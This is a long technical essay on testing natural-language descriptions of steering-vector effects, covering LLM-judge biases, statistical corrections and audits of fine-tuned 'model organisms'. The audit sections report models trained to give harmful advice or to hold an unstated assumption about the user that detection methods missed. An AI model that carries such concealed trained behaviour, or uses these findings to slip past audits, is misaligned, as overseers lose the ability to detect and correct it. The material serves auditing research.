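The judge's bias toward longer text is a problem if steering makes text shorter. Arawjo simulated a judge that rewarded length and a writing instruction that made answers shorter but 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. In the example he presents, the judge scored the improved answers 0.08 points *lower*, even though its scores agreed closely with the simulated human scores across individual answers. A steering vector that shortens answers could likewise seem to make them less helpful or less careful when it doesn't.

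A change in answer length can cause other real differences. Shorter answers have less room for examples and warnings, so "The answer contains a warning" may be true less often. The judge's verdict is then correct, but the difference it describes may be a side effect of the change in length. Comparing steered and unsteered answers of similar length shows whether the difference persists, although such pairs are no longer a random sample.

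#### Text like the judge's own

Several studies have examined whether judges favor their own writing. This is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as the extra probability that a judge favors its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior one from another model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges at first seemed to favor their own choices, but a statistical model fitted to all ten judges and controlling for quality showed no significant self-preference on any dimension. The result varied substantially between judges, so any particular judge may still favor its own choices.

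In a steering comparison, the same model writes both sets of text, so a judge's general preference for that model's answers would affect both equally, but a preference for familiar text would not. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor text with low perplexity, meaning text that they would themselves have been likely to produce. If the unsteered model is also the judge, the unsteered answers are what it would write itself, and the steered ones are often less predictable to it. Descriptions that sound like praise, such as "The answer is well organized", may then seem truer of the unsteered text.

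Poor fluency can also make a property harder to recognize. Suppose the judge recognizes only 55% of closing questions in the steered answers because some are garbled, while its other error rates stay the same. The measured steered rate drops to 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 23.5%, slightly below the 24% measured without steering, which hides a real ten-point effect. This is another reason to use a moderate steering strength.

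#### Agreement with the stated hypothesis

A judge has to be told the description it is checking, and may simply agree with it. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The difficulty of the task may explain part of this, since spotting bad feedback requires understanding the program.

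A judge with these error rates, a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, would be almost useless for detecting small effects. It would report closing questions in 81.3% of steered answers and 79.2% of unsteered ones, and testing 60 candidates would take about 12,500 steered texts and 12,500 unsteered ones. Closing questions are much easier to recognize than bad feedback, but a description such as "The answer gives poor advice" may not be much easier to check.

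Other evidence points in the opposite direction. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, once with two neutral options, such as "valid" or "void", and once as yes-or-no questions. In English, the models answered "no" between 31% and 203% more often than they chose the equivalent neutral option. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, so the bias seems to be toward the word "no" rather than toward disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

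We therefore can't assume that a judge leans toward yes. Offering neutral options is a sensible precaution, for example by asking whether an answer ends with a question or with something else. Comparisons need similar care, because words like "more" and "less" in a question can also bias a model's answer toward those words.

A judge's tendency to say yes or no usually reduces the measured difference between steered and unsteered text if it affects both equally. It can create a difference if the judge knows which answers are steered and what effect someone expects. The judge should therefore see neutral labels in random order, as the proposer does. The study of self- and other-labels supports this, since it found that labels about who wrote a text can bias a judge in either direction. But hiding the labels doesn't help when the text itself reveals which answer is steered, and a judge may well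 guess that a repetitive answer is the steered one.

### Vague descriptions

A judge's biases have more influence when a description can be interpreted in several ways. If asked which of two answers is more thoughtful, one judge may choose the longer or more polished answer. Another may choose the one that shows more doubt, and a third the one that shows more sympathy with the user.

Running two judges on the same texts helps to identify such descriptions. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleading, because two judges who say yes to nearly everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

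κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given each judge's rate of yes answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| The answer ... | Each judge says yes | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ends with a question to the user | 25% | 95% | 62.5% | 0.87 |
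| is thoughtful | 80% | 72% | 68% | 0.13 |

In this invented example, 72% agreement on thoughtfulness is barely better than chance. Dunlap and colleagues dropped axes with a kappa below 0.2, so they would have dropped "thoughtful". It is usually worth rewriting such a description before discarding it. "The answer names a drawback of its own recommendation" may capture what the proposer noticed, and two judges are much more likely to agree on it. Like any revised description, it needs to be tested on fresh samples.

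A high kappa only means that the judges agree with each other. If both equate thoughtfulness with length, they can agree almost perfectly and both be wrong. Kappa can be low even for a clear property if it is very rare, because a few disagreements then outweigh the few cases where both judges say yes.

### Mistakes that proposer and judge share

Testing a description on held-out texts protects against accidental patterns, but not against a mistake that the judge makes every time. Suppose steering makes answers more hesitant, and the proposer mistakes hesitation for ignorance and suggests "The answer contains a factual error." If the same model then serves as judge, it may make the same mistake and find errors in hesitant answers. The false description will then pass on held-out texts, because the steered ones are hesitant too.

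In Zhong and colleagues' self-training experiment, the model's scores for its own suggestions rose much more than the human ratings did. Their main system used a different model, Flan-T5, fine-tuned on crowdworkers' judgments, to score GPT-3's suggestions.

Using a different model as judge is a good precaution, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. A shared weakness can also hide a real effect. VibeCheck's proposer missed invented facts, and even if a person had added "invents facts" to the list of candidates, a judge that lacked the correct facts couldn't have confirmed it.

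For the same reason, adding more judges helps less than one might expect. When Yang and colleagues took the majority verdict from repeated samples of the same small model, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote per question to 48.2% with five. In their experiments, the errors of repeated votes were correlated at 0.66 to 0.97, and panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Averaging can also leave a shared bias intact, as it did with the six-model panel in Arawjo's essay example.

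A majority vote may also be the wrong rule if most judges are biased in the same direction. Jain and colleagues got better results by rejecting a piece of feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected it. This reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback from 4.8 percentage points with a majority vote to 2.8. But the right threshold depends on the task, and they needed human labels to find it.

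They also found that about 10% of the judges' outputs were missing or didn't match the required format. If this happens more often with steered text, leaving out the missing verdicts makes the steered and unsteered sets less comparable, so the rate in each set is worth checking.

### Replacing the judge with a count

A short program can check some properties without a judge, such as whether an answer ends in a question mark, and it applies the same rule to both sides. Kempf and colleagues checked several of their findings this way. They searched for the characters that make up a table and found that a preview version of a Gemini model used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version. Their judge had reported a difference in table use in 11.4% of pairs, close to the 13.2-point difference from the count. They also confirmed that one fine-tuned model wrote shorter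 answers, averaging 68.1 tokens instead of 495.8.

A count must still match the description. A program that only checks whether the last character is a question mark will miss "Is the stain still wet? Tell me and I can suggest something," and will count a rhetorical question at the end. If steering changes how often these cases occur, the count's error rates will also differ between steered and unsteered text. Reading a few dozen texts of each kind is usually enough to find such problems and fix the rule, as long as those texts are left out of the final test. Few interesting properties can be counted this easily, though, and a description such as "the answer flatters the user" still requires a judge.

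### Correcting the rates with human labels

If people label a random subset of the texts, their labels can be used to estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which reverses the earlier equation for p:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the measured 31% becomes (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 30%, and the measured 24% becomes 20%.

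Steered and unsteered text need separate error rates. In the earlier example with no real effect, the measured rates were 28% for steered text and 24% for unsteered text because the judge's false-positive rates were 15% and 10%. Correcting each measured rate with the error rates for its own side gives 20% for both. If someone labels only unsteered texts and applies those error rates to both sides, the unsteered rate is still 20%, but the steered rate becomes (0.28 − 0.10) / 0.70 ≈ 26%. The spurious difference grows from four points to almost six.

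Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. Gemma 3 answered biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5. A judge that was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points. Fiedler recommends calculating Youden's J for each model and treating the comparison with caution if the two values differ or either is low.

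The correction also adds random error, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on real comparisons of chat answers. With none of them was the corrected estimate more precise than simply using the human labels. Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise:

θ = H + λ(P − P_H)

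H is the rate that people find in the labeled texts, P_H is the rate that the judge finds in the same texts, and P is the rate that the judge finds in all texts. Suppose people find closing questions in 33 of 100 labeled steered answers. The judge finds them in 35% of those answers but in 31% of all 500 steered answers, which suggests that the labeled answers contain slightly more closing questions than usual. The weight λ depends on the quality of the judge and is about 0.7 here, so the estimate is 0.33 + 0.7 × (0.31 − 0.35) ≈ 30%. With a useless judge, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

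The table compares the methods for 500 separate texts per side, 100 of them labeled by people, and a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on both sides.

| Method | Average estimate of the ten-point difference | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 7 points | 2.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 10 points | 6.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | About 10 points | 7.7 points |
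| Prediction-powered inference | 10 points | 4.8 points |

Prediction-powered inference is the better choice here because the labeled texts can be drawn at random from the texts under test. Even so, an error of 4.8 points is too large to test 60 candidates. With 200 labels per side, the error falls to about 3.7 points, which gives a single description a nearly 80% chance of passing. It makes sense to screen the candidates with the judge and use human labels only for the few descriptions that someone intends to rely on.

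Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, from raters who don't know which condition a text comes from. Adjusting the judge's prompt using those same texts would make the judge seem more accurate than it is. He also recommends making the correction no matter how well the judge agrees with people. In one of his simulations, with a strongly biased judge and yes-or-no labels, kappa between the judge and humans was 0.81, but uncorrected tests still found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time.

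The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so errors in those labels carry over into the judge's estimated error rates, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. If people who skim the answers miss a tenth of the closing questions, the corrected rates will be 27% and 18% instead of the true 30% and 20%, just as if those people had labeled every text. A further correction can recover the true rates if the human error rates are known and people and the judge don't tend to err on the same texts. The second condition is doubtful for steered text, because an answer garbled enough to confuse the judge may confuse a human reader too.

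## Effects that the description misses

Testing a description shows whether it is true of more steered than unsteered texts, and by how much. It doesn't show whether the vector has other effects, because a test covers only descriptions that someone has proposed. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their own evaluation has this limit. It scores the differences a method reports but can't count the ones it misses.

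A description can even pass comfortably without naming the main change. Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared its answers with those it gave without the instruction. They searched for a description separately on each of 35 groups of prompts, each meant to test for some other trait. Nearly every group produced a description that passed on held-out texts, but on average only 65% of the groups produced one that matched the persona. The rest mostly named a related, less specific trait. Those descriptions still had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the correct ones, so they were hard to identify from the test results alone.

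### A trained behavior that two methods missed

Kempf and colleagues tested two methods on models whose differences they already knew. In each comparison, both models answered 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the researchers tested the resulting descriptions on 500 held-out prompts. One method had a language model list the differences within each pair of answers, then grouped similar notes from all the pairs and condensed each group into a description. It dropped a group if fewer than 65% of its notes attributed the difference to the same model. The other method was Jiang and colleagues' SAE reader, changed mainly to read the prompt as well as the answer. Without the prompt, the reader couldn't tell whether "Yes, you should do it" was harmless advice about helping a friend or alarming advice about hurting one.

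The first model organism was a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and the second was a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The table shows some of the descriptions of both models.

| Model | The fine-tuned model ... | Method | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 3.4% | 100% |
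| Qwen | gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice, often with too much confidence | SAE | 17.2% | 96.5% |
| Qwen | gives much shorter answers | Language model | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemma | gives much shorter answers | Language model | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemma | repeats itself | Language model | 13.6% | 94.1% |
| Gemma | confidently makes things up | Language model | 26.5% | 72.0% |

Both methods found the harmful advice. The 3.4% is only 17 of the 500 held-out pairs, so the true accuracy could be as low as 84%. The looser SAE description applied five times as often.

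Neither method found the assumption about the user's gender. Their descriptions of the Gemma model all seem to be true, but they describe side effects of fine-tuning. Someone who didn't know about the training would have had well-supported descriptions and no sign that they left out the intended behavior.

#### Why the methods missed it

The researchers first checked that the fine-tuning had worked by asking the model what to wear to a wedding, and it assumed a female user. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to bring out this assumption, and only 57 scored at least 4 out of 5. For each of these, they generated 200 answers from the fine-tuned model and 200 from the original. Two judges found that under 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. The overall rate was slightly higher for the original model.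 A larger search through 19,855 prompts found 513 with the top score, and these showed no significant difference either.

Even if the fine-tuned model had assumed a woman in 7% of its answers to the 57 suitable prompts and the original model never had, only about four of the 1,000 pairs would have shown the difference, too few for any proposer to be expected to find it.

The judge was also inconsistent. Two packing guides for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge marked only one of them as assuming a female user. So even if a proposer had guessed the behavior, the test might have rejected it.

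Kempf and colleagues conclude that prompts chosen for the purpose, or a method with access to the model's activations, might have revealed the assumption. They also compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where the differences were subtler. The language model's descriptions averaged 63.4% accuracy there and the SAE's averaged 72.3%, while both averaged above 87% on the fine-tuned models. Running both methods covers more than running either one twice, because only the SAE method explicitly reported that one Gemini version used more mathematical notation, and only the language model's descriptions mentioned the Qwen model's short answers.

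### Rare effects

If a trait appears in 3.4% of steered texts, a batch of 20 has about a 50% chance of containing no example of it (0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50), and a batch of five has an 84% chance. Of the ten discovery batches in the sampling plan, about five would contain the trait, and one or two would contain it more than once. A proposer that looks for traits that several answers in a batch share will probably miss it.

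Reading each pair separately avoids this problem, because the language model only has to detect the trait when it occurs, and the grouping step collects the notes from all batches. This may be why Kempf and colleagues' method found the harmful advice. Reading pairs separately requires one language model call per pair instead of one per 20 pairs.

A rare trait can be easy to confirm once someone proposes it. If the trait never occurs without steering, every pair that shows it points the same way. Twelve such pairs are enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 60 candidates, since a fair coin lands the same way twelve times in a row with probability 2 × 0.5¹² ≈ 0.0005. In 500 held-out pairs, a trait with a rate of 3.4% appears 17 times on average, and at least twelve times in over 90% of samples. The closing question in the running example affects three times as many answers but has only a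 76% chance of passing. A description is therefore more likely to miss a rare trait that occurs only with steering because nobody proposed it than because it failed the test.

This no longer holds at still lower rates. A trait that is ten times rarer, at 0.34%, will be absent from all 200 steered discovery texts about half the time, and the 500 held-out pairs will contain fewer than two examples on average. If a search through n texts finds no example of a trait, the true rate could still be about 3/n, which is 0.6% for 500 texts. Such a rate may matter a great deal if the trait is encouraging self-harm and the model answers a million requests a day.

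### Slight shifts in every text

An effect can also be present in every steered text but too weak to see in any one of them. Suppose words that address the reader, such as "you" and "your", make up 5% of unsteered text and 6% of steered text. A 200-word answer then contains 10 of these words on average without steering and 12 with it. If the words occur independently, the number typically varies by about 3 from answer to answer, which is more than the difference steering makes.

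The description "The answer addresses the user as 'you'" is true of nearly every answer, steered or unsteered, so its validity is about zero. An SAE reader that records only whether a feature appears somewhere in a text misses the change in how often such words appear for the same reason. Comparing pairs of answers is of limited help. The steered answer contains more of these words in about 63% of pairs and fewer in 29%, but a judge would have to count them to tell 12 from 10, and it will probably call most pairs a tie or decide on some other impression.

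A program that counts words can detect this difference by averaging over many pairs. Over 500 pairs, the average difference is 2 words with a standard error of 0.2, so z is about 10. A reader who takes the texts one at a time can't combine the evidence this way. This is another reason to run a word count alongside the proposer, and the program can also measure sentence lengths and punctuation.

Shifts in meaning are harder to detect, because there may be nothing to count. If every answer becomes slightly more cautious, a judge can rate caution on a scale of 1 to 100, and we can compare the average ratings for steered and unsteered text. This works only if the ratings respond to small changes, which they won't if the judge gives nearly every answer a 70.

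### Effects that differ between prompts

Studies of steering vectors built for a known purpose show how much a vector's effect can vary between prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most about a particular trait or attitude. For each set, they built a vector from contrasting answers, varied its strength from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how the gap between the model's scores for the two options changed on each question.

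The vector's effect varied widely across the questions in every set. In several sets, it shifted the model's answers away from the behavior on almost half of the questions. In some sets, the questions formed two distinct clusters, and in some of these the vector shifted answers toward the behavior in one cluster and away from it in the other.

Part of the variation came from how the answer options were arranged, not from the behavior. Tan and colleagues had balanced the options so that the wanted answer was equally often A and B, but some vectors worked better when it was A and others when it was B. A description such as "makes the model more willing to accept correction" would be true of such a vector on average but would omit this dependence.

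Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of questions and a Llama 2 model. Their vectors worked on average, but had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the set.

Both studies read the scores directly from the model instead of sampling answers, so these reversals are not sampling noise. But a tiny move in the wrong direction counts as much as a large one, and many of these moves may not change an answer. Braun and colleagues caution that they tested only one model, and only on multiple-choice questions. Reversals may be more or less common in free text.

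#### What an average hides

The next table gives an invented example in which the property is the presence of a numbered list. Half the requests ask for advice and half ask for facts. Each row gives the share of answers with a list.

| Effect of steering | Advice | Facts | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The same on all requests | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| On advice only | 50% | 30% | 40% |
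| Reversed on facts | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Opposite and equally large | 50% | 10% | 30% |

Three different effects give the same validity of 0.10. In the last row, the vector changes the use of lists by 20 points on every kind of request, but the validity is zero, so the description will not pass however many samples are used.

Testing each kind of request separately reveals this. With 250 held-out pairs of each kind, the last row gives z values of about 4.7 for advice and −5.8 for facts, both far past the significance threshold after any correction for 60 candidates. Splitting the prompts reduces statistical power somewhat, mainly because each test has half as many pairs. The groups, like the proposer's batches, should depend only on the requests.

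Pope and colleagues cluster prompts with similar meanings, then test each description on new prompts from its own cluster and on prompts from the other clusters. When they edited ten facts in a Llama model and compared completions of Wikipedia sentences, the average AUC was 0.709 within the cluster and 0.608 outside it. Guessing would give 0.5, so about half of the advantage over guessing disappeared outside the cluster. After they edited a fact about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model tended to drift toward Albanian and Soviet politics on unrelated prompts. A standard test that measures only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change in the same model.

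Gao and colleagues tested one way to predict from activations which prompts a vector will affect. For each prompt, they computed the difference in activations between the plain request and the same request with an instruction to express the concept. Prompts with similar differences did not need similar steering strengths before the concept appeared (the correlation was −0.034). Braun and colleagues had more success with whole sets of questions, finding that steering was more reliable when the individual examples used to build a vector all pointed in roughly the same direction. So we may be able to predict that a vector will be erratic, but we still have to generate text to find out on which prompts.

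### Measuring what is left over

We can estimate how much a description misses without knowing what it misses. Let P(x) be the probability that the steered model produces text x, for a randomly chosen prompt, and Q(x) the same probability for the unsteered model. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if the two models write every text equally often, and 1 if no text can come from both.

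A description's validity, V, cannot exceed this distance, TV. Let A be the set of texts of which the description is true. V is the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over the texts in A. This sum is largest when A contains exactly the texts that are more probable with steering, because any other text adds zero or a negative amount. The largest possible sum is therefore the total by which P exceeds Q on those texts. Since P and Q each sum to 1, this equals the total by which Q exceeds P on the other texts. Each total is half of Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, which is TV.

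The same distance limits how well anyone can tell steered from unsteered texts. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains this for detectors of machine-written text. If the two sources are equally common, the best possible strategy is to name the source that is more likely to have produced the text, and its error rate is ½(1 − TV). Its accuracy is therefore ½(1 + TV), and no classifier can do better, however clever it is. If a classifier achieves accuracy a on new texts, it follows that

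TV ≥ 2a − 1

In the running example so far, steering changes only the closing question. The distance is therefore 0.10, and even the best possible classifier would be right only 55% of the time, the same as a classifier that uses only the description.

Suppose a classifier trained on steered and unsteered answers reaches 70% accuracy on held-out prompts. The distance must then be at least 0.40. The description has a validity of 0.10, so most of the detectable difference is still undescribed. With 500 steered and 500 unsteered test texts, the accuracy is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, which puts the lower limit for the distance between 0.34 and 0.46, and the conclusion holds anywhere in that range.

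#### What the gap can consist of

Validities don't add up, so a gap of 0.30 need not mean three more effects like the first. If a second property also rises from 20% to 30%, independently of the closing question, the best accuracy using both is 57.5%, and the distance is 0.15 rather than the 0.20 obtained by adding the validities. Reaching 70% would take about twenty independent changes of this size. The gap could therefore be one large effect that the proposer overlooked or many small ones, and finding one large effect takes a different kind of search from finding many small ones.

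The small effects that a description misses are likely to include changes in word frequencies. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognize which of several models wrote a text, and these were 97.1% accurate for five well-known chat models. Shuffling the words in every text barely reduced accuracy, which means that word choice carried much of the information. But accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the texts, so the models differed in content too.

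These results suggest two checks. A classifier trained only on word counts shows how much of the 70% comes from vocabulary, and the words with the largest weights are candidates for effects the description missed. We can also remove the closing question from every answer and retrain the classifier. If its accuracy hardly falls, it was relying on something else. This second check is harder to apply to other properties, because few are as easy to remove as a final sentence.

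If a classifier separates random-vector samples from unsteered ones equally well, the leftover difference may have little to do with the vector's direction.

#### When the classifier fails

A classifier with accuracy near 50% is much weaker evidence that two sources of text match than one at 70% is that they differ. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) uses the same reasoning to compare generated text with a reference. A classifier with limited features can't have a lower error than the best possible classifier, so a low error shows that the sources differ, but a high error may only mean that the features were poor.

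One of Sun and colleagues' experiments shows how far the lower bound can fall below the true distance. They had one Llama model answer prompts both with random sampling and by always taking the most likely token. The second method gives exactly one answer to each prompt, and random sampling will hardly ever reproduce a long answer word for word, so the two sets of answers are almost perfectly distinguishable in principle and the true distance must be close to 1. The classifier reached 59.6% accuracy, which only proves a distance of at least 0.19. The experiment also shows that a large distance may not reflect any difference worth describing.

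Accuracy also depends on the number of training texts. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 texts from each model, and accuracy stopped improving at around that number. A classifier trained on only the 200 steered discovery texts will probably be much less accurate than it could be with more. Adding training texts is relatively easy, since we know which ones are steered and need no judge to label them.

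Longer texts usually help too. Schnell notes that extra text can't make the best possible classifier worse, but it doesn't always make it better. In the example with "you" and "your", the best possible accuracy is about 62% for 200-word answers and 76% for 1,000-word answers.

### Ways of finding more

#### Steering more strongly

Raising the steering strength can make a rare or slight effect visible. A description found this way must still pass a test at the strength people will use.

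Another method amplifies the change in token probabilities instead of the vector. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this to bring back failures that fine-tuning has suppressed. Applied to a steering vector, the rule would be

log r(t) = log q(t) + β [log p(t) − log q(t)] + constant

where q(t) and p(t) are the unsteered and steered probabilities of token t, and r(t) is the amplified one. With β = 1, this is ordinary steering. If the vector raises a token from 1% to 2% and the other tokens keep their proportions, β = 3 raises it to nearly 8%. The procedure has to run the model twice for every token, with and without the vector, and it amplifies accidental changes along with the interesting ones.

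Amplified samples are weak evidence of how common a behavior normally is. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), which tilts a model's token scores toward a chosen behavior, counted how many ordinary answers it took before one scored as high as a single amplified answer. The number ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behavior. In one Qwen model, the gap between ordinary and amplified scores was similar for political bias (48 points) and encouragement of self-harm (44 points), but matching an amplified answer took 63 ordinary answers for political bias and 898 for encouragement of self-harm.

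#### Choosing prompts for the purpose

Targeted prompts are the best way to find effects that depend on the request. Suppose a vector affects only questions about medication, which are 1% of all requests, and makes the model recommend a dose in 20% of its answers to them. The unsteered model never does this. We would expect one affected answer in 500 random prompts, but 20 in 100 questions about medication.

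Finding an effect that the description misses requires some idea of where to look. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) automates part of this work with a tool called SURF, which searches for prompts that provoke a given failure. It repeatedly shifts its search toward combinations of prompt attributes that have already provoked the failure. Because SURF starts from a description of the failure, it can only show where an already suspected effect appears. For an unlabeled vector, one could instead search for prompts on which the steered and unsteered token probabilities differ most. If no effect is suspected, the fallback is to test a broad list of request types, with enough prompts of each to reveal an effect.

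A report of a result from targeted prompts needs to include those prompts, because an effect's validity can depend on them. In this example, the validity is 0.20 on questions about medication and 0.002 in ordinary use.

#### Searching again where the description fails

A second search makes most sense on the pairs that the first description doesn't separate, for the reasons given for VibeCheck. The classifier can help choose which texts the proposer reads, as it did for Zhong and colleagues. For example, the classifier might learn to recognize a trait that appears in 3.4% of steered texts. If all of these texts are in the tenth of the steered set that it labels most confidently, 34% of that tenth has the trait. A batch of 20 texts from that tenth then contains about seven examples on average, compared with fewer than one in a batch from the whole steered set.

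The classifier has to learn the trait first, which is difficult when 200 steered texts contain only about seven examples of it. This is another reason to generate thousands of texts for training.

#### Comparing token probabilities

Comparing probabilities directly can reveal changes too rare to show up in any sample. Kempf and colleagues tried this on the two Gemini versions. They took answers written by one version, had both versions process them, and scored each position by

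KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two sets of probabilities. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and it is zero if the model is certain. The score is therefore highest where both models are confident and disagree. At the highest-scoring positions, the researchers sampled 20 short continuations from each version and asked a language model to describe the differences. Most concerned formatting, such as opening a formula with two dollar signs instead of one.

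The score favors that kind of difference. If each model assigns 99% probability to a different token, the score is about 40. In the running example, suppose the choice between stopping and adding a question happens at a single token, and steering raises the chance of a question from 20% to 30%. The score there is only 0.025, so the closing question would be far from the top of the list.

Averaging each token's change over many texts is better suited to small, consistent shifts. *Diff Mining* (2026) used this general approach to compare a fine-tuned model with its original on ordinary web text, and found that the pattern of the largest increases often depends strongly on position in the text. The closing question is an extreme case, since the vector changes one decision at the end of an answer that may be several hundred tokens long. Averaging over all positions would dilute the change several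 hundredfold, while averaging over only the last position in each answer would show it clearly.

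## Results on real steering vectors

A language model can often work out what a steering vector does from steered and unsteered text when the effect is strong, at least if the model also has some other clues. There is much less evidence about slight effects, such as the closing question in the running example. Several experiments with real vectors measured something other than whether a description is true, so their scores are easy to misread.

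### Identifying the training of 33 models

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used 33 model organisms built from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that a cake should bake at 450 degrees. Six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. Another six played a guessing game in which they hinted at a secret word. The last was the cat-loving model, which had learned its preference from lists of numbers.

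To make the steering vectors, the researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 passages of web text. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at a middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. The passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so a consistent difference meant that the training had left a trace in the model's activations on any text. The researchers then added these vectors to the fine-tuned model, so steering exaggerated a change that the model already had. The unsteered answers came from the same fine-tuned model.

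The describer was GPT-5, run as an agent, a language model that can use tools and work in several steps. It received one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 requests, along with some tokens read directly from the vectors. In some runs it could also send prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original. It then described what the fine-tuned model had been trained on, and another language model graded the description's accuracy from 1 to 5. A 2 meant the agent had identified the broad subject, such as cake baking, and higher grades required specifics such as the oven temperature. Other agents saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests, but could send up to 50 prompts.

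The table gives the share of models for which the agent reached each grade. The last two columns are for a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, which doesn't reason at length before it answers.

| What the agent saw | Own prompts | GPT-5, at least 2 | GPT-5, at least 4 | GPT-5 Chat, at least 2 | GPT-5 Chat, at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered answers and tokens | None | 82% | 24% | 94% | 39% |
| Steered answers and tokens | 5 | 91% | 30% | 97% | 60% |
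| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% | 12% | 6% |

The weaker agent probably wasn't better than GPT-5 at interpreting the evidence. Its grades come from a single run, while GPT-5's are averages over five runs, and grades of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 average 1.8. The weaker agent lost almost none of its ability when it had the steered answers, but most of it when it had only ordinary ones, so the evidence from the vectors must have been easy to interpret.

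The agents with ordinary answers did well mainly on the guessing-game models, which openly revealed the game. The bad-advice models were harder even with steering. Without prompts of its own, GPT-5 reliably noticed the harmful training or the odd behavior in only three of the six.

#### How much the steered text contributed

The tokens came from two methods, vocabulary projection and Patchscope, each of which supplied its 20 highest-scoring tokens for every vector. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats several words in pairs, inserts the vector at the last token, and records which words the model is then most likely to write. The tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the cat-loving model, and "stocks" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice. An agent could have named either subject from these lists without reading any steered text.

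The steered answers also contained clues about the steering vectors. When asked for the joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the finance model began with "Triple the risk to make returns". But none of the agents in the table saw steered answers without the tokens, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 82%. Running one agent with only the answers and another with only the tokens would show this, and both kinds of evidence already exist for all 33 models.

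The researchers measured the steered text by itself in another way, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. The steered answers were much closer to the fine-tuning data than the unsteered answers, so the subject of the training was present in the steered text. But this measurement requires the fine-tuning data, which someone with an unlabeled vector doesn't have. A reader without the data might still fail to describe the subject.

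The agent sometimes used more than the initial 20 pairs, because it had a tool to retrieve further steered answers that the researchers had stored in advance. The 82% is therefore not an estimate of what 20 pairs of 200-character excerpts alone can reveal.

### Why these vectors were so easy to read

The training data for each model had a single theme. The researchers suspected that a model could lower its training loss by representing that theme whatever the text. To test this, they took the fine-tuned model's activations and replaced only the component along the vector with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in two of the three, so the constant push toward the theme had been making those predictions worse. The result for the third model was unclear, because replacing activations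 along almost any direction disrupted it.

This experiment also suggests a better control than the random vectors in the sampling plan. A vector of random numbers may have little effect only because later layers hardly use its direction. The researchers instead ran the original model on chat text, picked two token positions at random, and subtracted one activation from the other. The resulting vector probably points in a direction the model uses. Rescaled to the steering vector's length, it would make the random-vector samples a more demanding comparison.

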